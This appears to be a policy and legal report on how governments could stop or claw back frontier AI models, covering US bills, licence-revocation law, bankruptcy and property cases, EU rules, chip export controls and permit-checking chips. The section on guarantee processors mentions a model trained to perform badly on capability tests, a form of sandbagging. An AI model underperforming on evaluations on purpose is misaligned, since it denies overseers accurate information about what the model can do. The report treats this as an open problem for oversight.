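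The FRONTIER Act would mainly give the government an emergency stop. Licensed evaluators would regularly assess the largest developers, those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. They would check whether each developer had reduced catastrophic risk enough for its models' expected benefits to outweigh it. If an evaluator found that a developer's safeguards fell short but that no catastrophe was imminent, it could recommend corrections, and Commerce could order another assessment to check whether they were made. Breaking the assessment rules could bring fines of up to $1 million a day and a court order to comply. But the Secretary could not use an emergency order to withdraw the model until the shortfall became an imminent catastrophic risk.

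Northmoor, the hypothetical developer that lost its compute after its safeguards failed a cyberattack test, would probably have kept its access under this Act, because a failed test shows that a safeguard is weak but doesn't show that an attack causing $1 billion in damage is imminent. If the Secretary does find an imminent risk, the order can work much like a conditional approval. It could let a company keep serving vetted customers as long as certain safeguards stay in place, and list what the company must do before it can serve everyone.

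Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar discussed a broader power, according to a Reuters report relayed in September by *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Developers would have a duty to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and the government could block certain models it judged unsafe, subject to challenge in federal court. The senators had published no text and were still discussing how much power the government would have and who would run the tests. The power could support a conditional approval if the final wording let officials block a model because its developer had failed in its duty of care, but it would be another emergency stop if they could act only against an imminent disaster.

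Some proposals would instead forbid development until the government acts. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September to ban the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). A developer can't meet this condition precedent by making its own model safer.

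### How high the threshold should be

The main argument for a high threshold is that officials may misuse a low one. The Cato Institute's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* argues that a government with wide discretion could shut down a model because it dislikes the company or the model's output. Cato, a libertarian think tank, therefore wants the threshold to be as clear-cut as possible and the government to defend any shutdown before a judge. It praises the harm figures in Anthropic's draft for this reason, though it is open to debate about the exact numbers. It acknowledges that stronger protections would slow the response to a real emergency.

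A high threshold also prevents some unnecessary disruption for users, because a false alarm from a single test would rarely be enough to shut down a safe model.

But figures such as 50 deaths or $1 billion are less objective when the harm hasn't happened yet, because an official has to estimate them, and the FRONTIER Act doesn't specify how likely the harm must be. The probability needed to justify a stop can vary greatly with the size of the harm. Suppose stopping a model for three months would cost its users and developer $500 million. Using the earlier formula, with *q* now standing for the chance that the model causes a disaster in those three months, a stop that would prevent $1 billion in damage is worthwhile if *q* is above one third. If it would prevent $20 billion in damage, the threshold falls to about 2.4%. An official who thinks the chance is 10% should therefore stop the model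 in the second case but not the first, although both meet the damage figure.

ARI prefers a lower threshold that would let the government restrict or pause deployment if a developer violates clear standards or its model poses a substantial risk to public safety. ARI points out that the three leading developers have each walked back or worked around their own safety commitments in the past two years, with no outside standard to stop them. If a government can act only when a catastrophe is imminent, a developer can ignore many smaller problems before the government can step in.

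ARI's case is stronger because an early breach, such as a missed security audit, is easier to prove and act on than an imminent catastrophe. Baker Botts notes that no incident recently disclosed by the leading laboratories had caused over $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. That could mean current models are safe enough, or that a government limited to the high threshold would have had few chances to correct bad practices before a disaster.

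A low threshold for stopping a model is fair only if the standards are clear. If they are vague, a test of "violates the rules" gives officials as much discretion as a test of "seems dangerous". Even a clear rule could do more harm than good if it let officials shut down a popular model over a late report.

One law could use both thresholds if it matched them to different penalties. If a developer missed a security deadline, officials could withhold its next tranche of compute or stop it from adding customers, and they would have to prove only that it was late. A full shutdown without notice would require evidence of an imminent catastrophe. This would let a regulator enforce ordinary safety requirements while strictly limiting its power to order an immediate shutdown.

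### Prospects after the midterm elections

In mid-September, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Congress' AI safety window is closing* that Congress had almost run out of time to act before the November midterms. In *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, Solender (2026) described Senators Hawley and Blumenthal pressing for a vote on a separate AI bill.

The Democrats then won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Neither of the main House bills had reached a floor vote. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page listed H.R. 9925 as pending in the Energy and Commerce Committee in September, and the AI Kill Switch Act was still in the Homeland Security Committee in late November. Bills that haven't passed expire when the old Congress ends in early January, so their sponsors would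 have to reintroduce them.

Trahan was already rewriting the FRONTIER Act. The original bill would block new state duties on transparency, auditing and incident reporting. Her outline of 19 November would let states keep laws that protect the public better than the federal one. Lau and colleagues report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Lieu, newly elected to the House Democratic leadership, hoped to pass his bill before the old Congress ended.

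President Trump could veto any bill the new Congress passes. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin calculates that supporters would need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and 67 in the Senate and 290 in the House to override a veto. If every Democrat voted in favour, supporters would need four Republican senators to pass a bill, and 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives to override a veto. Wiblin, who favours strong rules, thinks that to win that many votes, Congress might have to weaken a bill until it was not very useful. But he sees signs that kill switches could attract large majorities in both parties, so an emergency stop may be easier to enact than a power to withdraw models for ordinary safety breaches.

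## Legal limits on taking an approval back

Even if Congress let an agency withdraw a model's approval over a missed safety deadline, the developer could fight the withdrawal under older, more general laws. Courts have used such laws to block clawbacks even when their wording was clear. In the costliest American case, the government lost after spending more than four years trying to enforce a clause that would have automatically cancelled a radio licence.

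### Notice and a chance to comply

Section 558 of title 5 of the U.S. Code, *Imposition of sanctions; determination of applications for licenses* (2017), protects the holders of most federal licences. Before an agency starts proceedings to suspend or revoke a licence, it must tell the holder in writing which facts or conduct may justify the action, and give the holder a chance to show that it already complies or to start complying. The agency can skip both steps if the holder acted wilfully or if "public health, interest, or safety" requires it.

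A developer that deliberately gave evaluators the wrong model could therefore lose its licence without warning, and so could one whose model was helping with an attack in progress. A late report would normally fit neither exception. An agency might still argue that the public interest required it to act at once, but a court would probably ask why the matter was so urgent.

The section sets no minimum time for correcting a breach, so Northmoor's 30-day cure period would probably be long enough. The agency might owe Northmoor notice even though the approval lapses by itself. The section mentions only withdrawal, suspension, revocation and annulment, but a court might treat the lapse as a withdrawal. A letter on 1 June naming the tests that the safeguards failed would meet the notice requirement if it applies.

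Under section 558, if the holder of a licence for a continuing activity applies for renewal on time, the licence also stays in force until the agency makes a final decision. A one-year licence to serve a model would outlast the year if the agency had not decided by then, as Europe's conditional drug authorisations do. However, the application must be "timely and sufficient" under the agency's own rules. The agency could adopt a rule that no application is sufficient without a passing safety report. A licence whose holder had no such report should then end on its stated date.

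### The exemption for export controls

Section 4821 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, *Administrative procedure*, exempts export-control decisions from nearly all of this. It removes the duty to invite comments on new rules, the protections for licence holders in section 558, and the general right to ask a court to overturn an arbitrary decision. Its two exceptions preserve formal hearings for certain penalties.

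This exemption helped Commerce restrict Fable and Mythos with a letter that took effect immediately. Even without the exemption, Section 558(c) might not have helped Anthropic, because it protects licence holders and Anthropic had not needed a licence before the letter.

Export control often depends on speed. A company given 30 days' notice that a sale will become illegal can ship everything before the ban takes effect, and a developer could likewise send its weights abroad. The case for skipping notice is weaker for a hosted model, because users who keep access for another week don't receive the weights. They could still misuse the model during that week, so the case depends on how good the evidence of danger is.

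That speed puts the developer at a disadvantage. Commerce didn't have to show Anthropic its evidence first, and Anthropic couldn't have asked a court to weigh that evidence in the ordinary way. An earlier export statute had a similar exemption, and ACUS, a federal agency that studies administrative procedure, described licensing decisions under that statute as "final and unreviewable".

A developer can still argue that an agency violated the Constitution or plainly exceeded its statute, as Legion did when it disputed that remote use is an export. Constitutional claims have succeeded even in national-security cases. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, to sell its wind-farm projects near a Navy training site in Oregon. Although the statute barred courts from reviewing his decision, a federal appeals court held in 2014 that the government should have shown Ralls the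 unclassified evidence and let it respond. The court didn't decide whether Ralls could keep the wind farms. Ralls owned the projects outright, while a developer's interest in serving foreign customers is less clearly property.

### Automatic cancellation in FCC v. NextWave

In the 1990s the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which manages commercial radio spectrum in the United States, began auctioning licences for mobile phone services. Congress wanted small companies to be able to compete with established ones, so the FCC reserved some spectrum for them and let them pay in instalments. NextWave, a new company, won 63 licences in 1996 with bids of $4.74 billion, and 27 more in early 1997 for about $123 million. It paid about $500 million down.

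*FCC v. NextWave and Arctic Slope v. NextWave*, the FCC's brief to the Supreme Court by Clement, Wallace and colleagues, states that each licence depended on "full and timely payment" and that failure to pay would result in its "automatic cancellation". NextWave acknowledged the payment condition again in the loan documents it signed.

Many of the winners soon found they couldn't raise money at the prices they had bid. The FCC suspended payments and offered several ways to restructure, but it refused to forgive most of the debt because it thought doing so would be unfair to other bidders. Companies had until 8 June 1998 to choose an option, and the FCC would accept no late payment after 29 October. NextWave filed for bankruptcy on 8 June.

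NextWave first asked the bankruptcy court to reduce its debt. The court found that the 63 licences had been worth only about $1 billion when NextWave took on the debt, and let the company keep them for that amount. After an appeals court reversed this, NextWave offered to pay in full. The FCC refused because, under its rules, the licences had already been cancelled in October 1998. It auctioned the spectrum again and drew bids of $15.85 billion. Bankruptcy had given NextWave something like a free option, because the company had tried to pay less when the licences looked overpriced and now stood to keep them at the old price when they were worth three times as much.

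In June 2001 another federal appeals court ruled that the FCC could not cancel the licences. The government, NextWave and the new winners then negotiated a settlement that would have brought the public $10 billion, according to an FCC statement. At a U.S. House of Representatives hearing, one member complained that NextWave would get $6 billion. The deal depended on Congress passing a law by the end of the year, which it didn't do, according to a later FCC order.

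The Supreme Court ruled for NextWave by eight votes to one on 27 January 2003. It relied on section 525 of the Bankruptcy Code, under which a government body may not revoke a bankrupt company's licence "solely because" the company has failed to pay a debt that bankruptcy can discharge. *High Court Rebukes FCC in NextWave* (2003), an article from the American Bankruptcy Institute, sets out how Justice Scalia answered the FCC's arguments:

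- The FCC said it had cancelled the licences for a regulatory reason, since a bidder that couldn't pay was unlikely to make the best use of the spectrum. Scalia replied that the motive didn't matter, because the missed payment was what triggered the cancellation.
- The FCC called payment a condition of the licence rather than a debt. Scalia answered that "a debt is a debt", even if a regulator also makes it a condition.
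- The FCC said the ruling would conflict with the law on spectrum auctions. Scalia found that nothing in that law required cancellation as the penalty for late instalments. Selling on credit had been the FCC's own choice.

Justice Breyer dissented. He thought Congress had not meant to stop the government from repossessing something it had sold on credit.

The Court treated the FCC's cancellation of the licences as a revocation, even though it was described as "automatic". In the transcript of the argument before the U.S. Supreme Court (2002), the Chief Justice suggested that "automatic" should mean without any discretion. Clement, the FCC's lawyer, replied that the licences cancelled without further action but that the FCC could relax the payment deadline. The FCC had already relaxed it, as the first instalment was originally due in April 1997. A regulator that keeps moving the deadline will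 find it harder to argue that the permission ended without anyone deciding to end it.

The dispute ended with a settlement that the FCC (2004) valued at $4 billion or more in cash and returned spectrum, based on NextWave's original price. The FCC expected about $1.6 billion of that in cash, including the down payment. By then, much of the spectrum had gone unused for years.

### Payment and safety in an AI developer's bankruptcy

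A startup that loses its compute or customers may soon run out of money, so a clawback can cause it to file for bankruptcy. An automatic stay then freezes most actions against the company and its property. Government bodies can still use their "police and regulatory power" during the stay. According to a legislative note in the U.S. Code, Congress meant this exception to cover action to protect public health and safety, not action to protect the government's financial interest in the company's property.

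Courts have often applied that distinction. *Stay Doesn't Shield Debtor from Safety-Driven Enforcement Actions* (Kotler and Heaton, 2026) discusses a 2025 ruling in the bankruptcy of Black Diamond Energy. By contrast, the exception didn't apply when Vermont proposed to suspend a chiropractor's licence only because of unpaid taxes, according to the Department of Justice's *Bankruptcy And The Government As Regulator*.

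The exception can cover punishment for dishonesty as well as action against physical danger. In *In re: Luis Manuel Ruiz Ruiz* (FindLaw), Puerto Rico's milk regulator revoked a bankrupt farmer's licence for milk trafficking (selling milk a farmer didn't produce or lying about the amount). The farmer then failed to sell his milk quota, a tradeable right to produce a set quantity, so the regulator planned to auction it. Two lower courts blocked the auction, and the regulator waited at least three years for an appeals court to allow it.

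That court contrasted the quota with the airport slots of Gull Air, a bankrupt airline. Under federal rules, an airline automatically lost slots that it used less than 65% of the time, so the government had nothing left to take from Gull Air. Automatic reversion can therefore avoid the stay, but it couldn't avoid section 525 in NextWave's case, because the trigger there was an unpaid debt.

These rules would affect Northmoor's permissions in different ways:

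| What goes wrong during bankruptcy | Can Northmoor's permission end? |
|---|---|
| Its safeguards fail the agency's tests | Probably, since the failure concerns safety and isn't a debt |
| It doesn't pay an overdue licence fee | Probably not, if the missed payment alone triggers the cancellation |
| It doesn't replace a forfeited performance bond | Uncertain, because the bond supports safety but the duty involves money |
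| It breaks a safety term in a private cloud lease | Usually only if the bankruptcy court allows it |

On performance bonds, the agency could cite a 2001 appeals court ruling that let South Carolina demand financial guarantees from a bankrupt hazardous-waste company because the demand encouraged safe operation, and Northmoor would cite *NextWave* in response.

The cloud supplier is in a weaker position because it isn't a government body and can't use the regulatory exception. Northmoor could usually keep the lease if it corrected its breaches and showed it could meet the terms in future. A clause that ends a lease merely because the customer has gone bankrupt is generally unenforceable. But bankruptcy doesn't normally extend a lease past its end date, so short leases give the supplier some protection.

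Bankruptcy could also transfer the model to a new owner. Baker Donelson's *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* counts model weights among an AI company's most valuable assets and notes that a transfer may need regulatory clearance. If no clearance is required, an administrator trying to repay creditors might sell the weights to a buyer that no regulator has examined.

### Claims to property

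A solvent developer might argue that a clawback takes its property and that the government owes it compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, a 1984 Supreme Court case, the result depended on what the company had known when it applied for permission. To sell its pesticides, Monsanto had to give the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) health and safety data. It objected when Congress let the EPA publish some of the data and use them to assess competitors' products. The Court agreed that trade secrets in the data were property, but treated them differently depending on when Monsanto had submitted them:

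| Date of submission | What the law promised at the time | Could use or disclosure be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | No guarantee of secrecy | No |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | Secrecy for data marked as trade secrets | Yes |
| From 1 October 1978 | The EPA could use and disclose data on stated terms | No |

Under the last set of terms, Monsanto had knowingly exchanged its data for the right to sell. The Court accepted this exchange because the terms were rationally related to a legitimate government interest. If Northmoor had agreed in January to delete its weights after a failed test, it would have a weak claim to compensation in July. The agency's position would be much weaker if it had first introduced that requirement in June.

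Developers could reply with *Horne v. Department of Agriculture*. In that 2015 case, the government had demanded part of raisin growers' crops, almost half in one year, to support prices, and defended this as a condition of selling raisins. The Court held that selling a crop is not a special favour the government can grant in exchange for giving up a constitutional right, and distinguished raisins from Monsanto's hazardous pesticides. Whether a frontier model is more like a pesticide may depend on the evidence that it can do serious harm.

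These cases rest on the doctrine of unconstitutional conditions, which limits the government's power to make people give up a constitutional right in return for a benefit it could have refused. In *Dolan v. City of Tigard* (1994), a city would let a shopkeeper expand only if she gave up land for flood control and a bicycle path. She won because the city hadn't shown that its demand was roughly proportionate to the extra flooding and traffic. Courts developed this test for land permits and might not apply it to AI, but it is still a useful guide. Requiring a developer to delete weights after a failed security audit is closely related to the danger, while requiring it to give the government free use of the model is not.

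### Claims to free speech

Withdrawing a model stops it from producing text and people from reading that text, so both developers and users can invoke the First Amendment, which protects speech from government restriction. Courts haven't settled whether a model's answers are speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's answers as protected speech at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death. Supporters of protection argue that developers choose what a model will and won't produce, much as editors choose what to publish, and that readers have a right to receive information. Opponents reply that nobody intends any particular answer.

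Working attack code is easier to regulate than an essay. In 2001 an appeals court accepted that a program for breaking DVD encryption was partly speech, but upheld an order against posting it because the order targeted what the program did.

The government's reason for revoking an approval would also matter. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose the US market. The government's concern about the collection of Americans' data didn't depend on what users said. The government would have a similar defence for an order based on a failed cyberattack test. A condition requiring a model's political answers to please officials would probably be unconstitutional, even if the developer had agreed to it.

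If courts treat model outputs as speech, the procedure for revoking an approval may also have to change. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a film censor must decide quickly, go to court to stop a film, and prove its case there. Anthropic's draft bill, which would require Commerce to ask a judge to halt a model, comes closer to that standard than the June letter did.

According to Harvard Law Review, Legion also argued in its lawsuit that Fable and its answers were "informational materials", which the main US sanctions law shields from presidential control. Commerce had used a different statute, so the argument might have failed. The export rules have their own exception for widely disseminated software, but a model whose weights stay on private servers may not qualify.

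### Proportionality and the right to be heard in Europe

The EU AI Act gives developers procedural rights similar to those in section 558. Under Article 94, which borrows from EU product-safety law, the Commission must give exact reasons for a measure and normally allow the developer at least 10 working days to respond before it acts. In urgent cases it can act immediately and hear the developer afterwards.

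Proportionality requires a measure to suit its purpose and not to impose an excessive burden. It also favours the mildest step that would work, so the Commission would have trouble defending a total withdrawal if a new classifier or a limit on customers would remove the danger.

Two European court rulings from 2002 show how much evidence a regulator might need to withdraw an approval. The EU had banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic farmers used to speed up animals' growth, because it might cause antibiotic resistance in bacteria that infect people. Pfizer, its maker, argued that the science was too uncertain. The court upheld the ban because regulators can act before they have proof if they assess the evidence carefully and the risk is more than hypothetical.

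In the other case, the company Artegodan challenged the withdrawal of an appetite suppressant that had been on sale for years. The court ruled that the Commission lacked the power to withdraw it, and added that regulators needed new scientific evidence, not just a new opinion of the old evidence. A higher court upheld the ruling solely because the Commission lacked the power. For an AI model, a newly discovered jailbreak would be new evidence, but a regulator that had only lost confidence in old tests would have a weaker case.

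A lawsuit doesn't automatically suspend an EU measure. To get a suspension, the developer has to show that it would otherwise suffer serious and irreparable harm, and lost income usually doesn't qualify. Delay in court would therefore tend to favour the Commission.

### What drafting can and cannot cure

Northmoor's agency could prevent several of these disputes by adding terms to the approval:

1. If a report fails or is missing, the agency sends a written notice naming the unmet requirement.
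2. An application for renewal is incomplete without a passing report.
3. A safety failure ends the approval whether or not Northmoor owes any money.
4. Northmoor pays its fees in advance, and a bank guarantees the performance bond.
5. Nobody may receive the weights without the agency's approval, including a buyer in a bankruptcy sale.
6. Northmoor accepts any duty to delete weights before it receives compute.

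The fourth term makes payment a condition precedent, which would have prevented most of the FCC's problems. The bank's guarantee also helps because the bank pays with its own money, so Northmoor's bankruptcy generally doesn't stop the agency from collecting from the bank.

Licence terms can't give an agency a power that Congress has withheld, because section 558(b) forbids sanctions that the law doesn't authorise. Nor can they override bankruptcy law, which is why the FCC lost to NextWave even though the company had signed the terms. Congress can override it, and section 525 already has exceptions for certain farm-trade laws, including the one on licensing fruit and vegetable dealers. Congress could add another exception in a law on AI licensing.

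The terms also can't prevent a judge from ordering that things stay as they are while a case continues, even though under Northmoor's approval an appeal doesn't pause its deadlines. The benefit to Northmoor of such an order depends on how much compute it already has. The order would not open the third tranche if it were still closed, but if the agency had opened it before the tests, an order that kept the cluster running for 58 days would let Northmoor finish training.

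## Compute held under licence: export permits and chips that need renewal

Northmoor rented its chips, so its supplier could close the cluster when the approval lapsed. A developer that owns its chips can keep running them until someone stops it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) argues that compute is easier to control than the other ingredients of AI, because a seller can withhold a physical chip but data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy. The United States has relied on this since October 2022, when it began requiring licences to export advanced AI chips to China. The government attaches conditions to those licences and can revoke them.

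### Conditions on foreign data centres

In October 2024 BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, opened its "validated end-user" programme to foreign data centres. Data centres that BIS approved in advance could receive chips without a separate licence for each export. According to the Federal Register (2024), BIS could require the operator to secure its buildings and computers, keep out anyone working for blacklisted organisations, admit American inspectors, and limit the computing power it sold to countries of concern. Reviewers would also consider whether the host government had given assurances about safe and secure use.

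After approval, BIS's *§ 748.15 Authorization Validated End-User (VEU)* still required the operator to report twice a year on which chips it held, how it was using them and who its customers were. BIS could revise, suspend or revoke all or part of the approval.

In January 2025 BIS added much stricter guidelines as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, a plan to license advanced chips worldwide. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748* reproduces them. The main terms were:

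- A US company with worldwide approval could put at most half of its AI computing power outside the United States.
- An operator needed BIS's permission to train the most advanced models outside a list of close allies.
- It had to store those models' weights on dedicated machines and limit how fast data could leave through any connection to them.
- An accredited outside assessor had to certify its security every year.

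The limit on outgoing data shows how specific a security condition can be. If a thief could use a connection to copy the weights within six months, the operator had to restrict that connection to a narrow, closely reviewed API. For 2 terabytes of weights, the restriction applied to any connection faster than about 127 kilobytes a second. A popular chatbot sends out far more than that, so the rule would have covered most large services.

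Protecting weights was the closest these terms came to model safety. They didn't cover whether a model could help someone build a weapon or whether its safeguards worked. The guidelines also exempted deliberate publication, so an operator could have lost its chips for failing to protect a model's weights properly, but not for choosing to publish them.

BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, and formally rescinded most of it in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The law firm Katten reports in *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) that the data-centre programme ended with the rule.

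### The Gulf, China and federal land

After abandoning the worldwide plan, the Trump administration negotiated with individual countries. In November 2025 the Commerce Department let G42, an Emirati company, and Humain, a Saudi one, each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. In its announcement, the department made the sales conditional on security and reporting but didn't mention any tests of the models the companies would train or run.

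The terms for China were more detailed. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip there in exchange for a 25% fee to the US government (JD Supra, 2026). BIS then began reviewing such sales case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), exporters must certify that the sales won't materially delay American orders or divert manufacturing capacity from American customers. The buyer must also screen its own customers, and Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) adds that there must be safeguards on remote access.

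An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before export, but only to verify their "performance and security" (BIS, 2026). A Chinese developer could meet every condition and still train a model with no safeguards. Nvidia said in November 2026 that it had stopped selling H200s under licence (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*), so there may be little evidence of how well the conditions work.

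The clearest attempt to tie computing infrastructure to model safety was a domestic order that President Biden issued in January 2025, in his last week in office. It directed the Defense and Energy departments to lease federal land for AI data centres. Developers would have had to meet security standards and evaluate the national-security risks of the models they built there. A lease gives a government more leverage than an export licence because the government still owns the land. But President Trump revoked the order in July 2025, before any company had built a data centre under its terms, and replaced it with one meant to speed up construction.

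### What a revoked export licence leaves behind

Revoking an export licence stops further shipments but doesn't recover chips already delivered. Suppose Northmoor had ordered 100,000 chips for its own data centre abroad, and BIS revoked the licence after 60,000 had arrived. Northmoor could still complete its planned training run of 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, but it would take 145 days instead of 87. If all 100,000 had arrived, revocation wouldn't delay the run, and Northmoor would lose only future purchases.

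BIS can also prosecute a buyer that breaks its licence conditions, and that threat may be enough to make a company with American customers and bank accounts comply. But to shut down the chips physically, somebody has to get into the building, usually with the host government's help. A cloud supplier can cut off a customer's access to rented chips within minutes because the chips never leave the supplier's control.

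In November 2026, BIS issued a rule to extend its control to chips that have already been delivered. Chinese companies that couldn't buy the best chips had been renting them in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore. Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or other embargoed countries. If a data centre starts doing this with chips it already has, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer that needs permission, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains.

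The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of chip power. An H200 has about 15,800 units, so the limit equals about 760 H200s. Completing 10<sup>26</sup> operations on 760 chips would take about ten years at the 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second assumed for each of Northmoor's chips. The rule therefore covers customers that could not train a frontier model in any practical time. The licence depends on the customer's identity, not on the safety of its models.

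Data centres that already provided this much computing power to such customers have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence. Those that don't will "face future export restrictions", according to the rule as quoted by Morrison Foerster, so even here the explicit penalty is the loss of future chips.

A court may strike down the rule, because it departs from BIS's earlier advice on remote use, which also cast doubt on the June order against Anthropic. WilmerHale adds that BIS had supported a bill to give it this authority, but the bill hasn't become law. BIS also now says that some of these arrangements have been illegal since 2023, which The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) mocks as retroactive. Companies that relied on the earlier advice when they built data centres could reasonably object that nobody told them about this condition before they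 bought the chips.

### How a chip could check its own permit

Researchers have proposed making chips that need a valid permit to work at full speed. The basic version, called offline licensing, relies on digital signatures. The licensing authority holds a secret private key, which it uses to sign permits. Anyone with the matching public key can check a signature, but can't forge one. The process has six steps:

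1. The manufacturer gives each chip a unique identity and stores the authority's public key in it, where the owner can't replace it.
2. The operator asks the authority for permits for its chips.
3. If the operator has met the requirements, the authority signs a permit for each chip. The permit covers a fixed period or a fixed number of operations.
4. The operator loads the permit onto the chip, which checks the signature and rejects a permit that somebody has altered or that belongs to another chip.
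5. The chip counts its running time or operations in protected memory, so the owner can't reset the count or use an old permit again.
6. When the allowance runs out, the chip slows down or stops until the operator loads a new permit.

The chip never has to contact the authority, because the operator can load the permit onto the chip as a file. A developer can therefore keep its cluster off the internet to protect its model weights.

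In 2024, James Petrie, a researcher in hardware security for AI, described a simple version of offline licensing that would use only firmware, the basic software built into a chip. The chip would need protected memory and would have to block both unapproved firmware and a return to older versions. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, appeared from public documents to have all three features already, so Petrie thought existing chips might support offline licensing within a year. A RAND working paper the same year proposed exempting chips with such controls from some export restrictions. This would give manufacturers a commercial reason to add the controls, because they could sell to customers the restrictions would otherwise block.

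### Adding a second processor

A simple permit of this kind controls only how much a chip computes. It applies equally whether the chip is used for a hospital's chatbot or a new frontier model, and it doesn't show whether 100,000 chips are working on the same training run.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie and three colleagues, 2025) proposes addressing this with a second chip, called a guarantee processor. It would sit between the AI chip and the outside world and could see all data and instructions going in or out. Both chips would be inside a sealed enclosure. If somebody tampered with the enclosure, it would erase the secret keys and could also permanently disable the AI chip.

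Guarantee processors in different machines could combine their records to confirm that a model used less than a certain amount of compute, without revealing the exact figure, or to require a licence only for jobs above a certain size. They could also run tests during training and stop it if the model became too capable. The chips would then enforce the safety requirement as well as the deadline. However, a developer might train its model to do badly on the tests, which Petrie and his colleagues call a very difficult open problem.

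Guarantee processors could also encrypt a model's weights before they leave the enclosure, so that only approved chips could decrypt and run them. If those chips needed current permits, a developer that lost its permission might still have a copy of the weights but be unable to use it. An export licence cannot prevent a developer from using weights it already has. Encryption would prevent this only if no unencrypted copy had ever left the enclosures, and the developer's staff would still know how to train another model.

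### A 90-day permit that nobody renews

Suppose Northmoor owns its 100,000 chips. On 1 January 2027 the authority signs permits that last 90 days, to the end of 31 March. Northmoor must pass a security audit by then to get new permits, but it fails. The authority signs no new permits, and from 1 April the chips run at 1% of their normal speed.

The effect depends on when Northmoor started its run of 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations:

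| | Started on 1 January | Started on 1 March |
|---|---|---|
| Share complete on 31 March | 100%, finished on 28 March | 36% |
| Time to finish on the slowed chips | None needed | About 15 years |
| What Northmoor holds on 1 April | The finished model | A partly trained model |

If Northmoor started the run in January, the permit expires three days after the run ends, too late to stop it. A time limit gives the authority leverage over training only if the limit is shorter than the run, and the authority may not know in advance how long the run will take.

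Permits that allow a fixed number of operations avoid this problem. If each permit covered 2 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations, the whole cluster could complete 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>, the same as the first tranche in Northmoor's original terms. At full speed the permits would run out in about six days, and the authority would sign the next set only after the developer passed an audit. A grantor could then release compute in tranches even to a developer that owned all its chips, without relying on a cloud supplier to count the operations.

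Hardware that stops automatically could also conflict with section 558. Northmoor's chips would slow down on 1 April even if a pending renewal application kept its licence valid. The agency would have to sign short bridging permits in such cases. It would need to do the same to give Northmoor's customers 14 days to move to another supplier.

The hardware can enforce a refusal, but officials who would have extended a deadline on paper can just as easily sign another permit.

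### How close the technology is

Checking a chip's location is much closer to widespread use than requiring the chip to have a permit to run. In one method, a trusted computer sends the chip a signal and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within a thousandth of a second must be within about 150 kilometres. A slow reply doesn't prove that the chip is farther away, because congestion can delay the signal. The CAIS Action Fund, a US campaign group that supports chip tracking, claims that the method can locate a chip to within about 50 miles and needs only a software update.

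Signal checks also appear to be cheap. In September 2026 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington research group, found that they cost less than the other main ways to locate chips, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). The alternatives are inspections and sworn statements from companies.

Industry has given mixed accounts of whether chip tracking would work. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which counts Nvidia as a member, called the proposed requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat and former physicist who has designed chips, said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this." According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's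 Doubts* (2026), the representatives never put this in writing and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for confirmation. Nvidia later announced that it would require certain foreign cloud companies to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track where chips are, and this supports Foster's account.

The full system with guarantee processors would need much more work. In 2025 its designers were confident that some version was feasible, but expected early versions to be less secure and to support only simpler rules. It would also cost more than a software update, since each unit needs a second processor and a sealed enclosure, and the manufacturer has to protect the supply chain well enough for rival governments to trust the hardware. Sastry and colleagues warned in 2024 that although some forms of compute governance were already in trials, others still needed fundamental research.

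### The chip-security bills

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require a way to track advanced AI chips sold abroad. Chipmakers would also have to tell the government if they suspected a chip had reached a prohibited user, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. Support for the bill grew in November 2026 because of a criminal investigation into whether Megaspeed, a Singaporean customer of Nvidia, had smuggled chips to China. Megaspeed says it follows export laws.

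By then the Senate's version of the annual defence bill included the Act, as The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported. Eastland wrote in December that the last lawmaker whose consent was needed had agreed to keep it in the final version. Congress hadn't yet passed the defence bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

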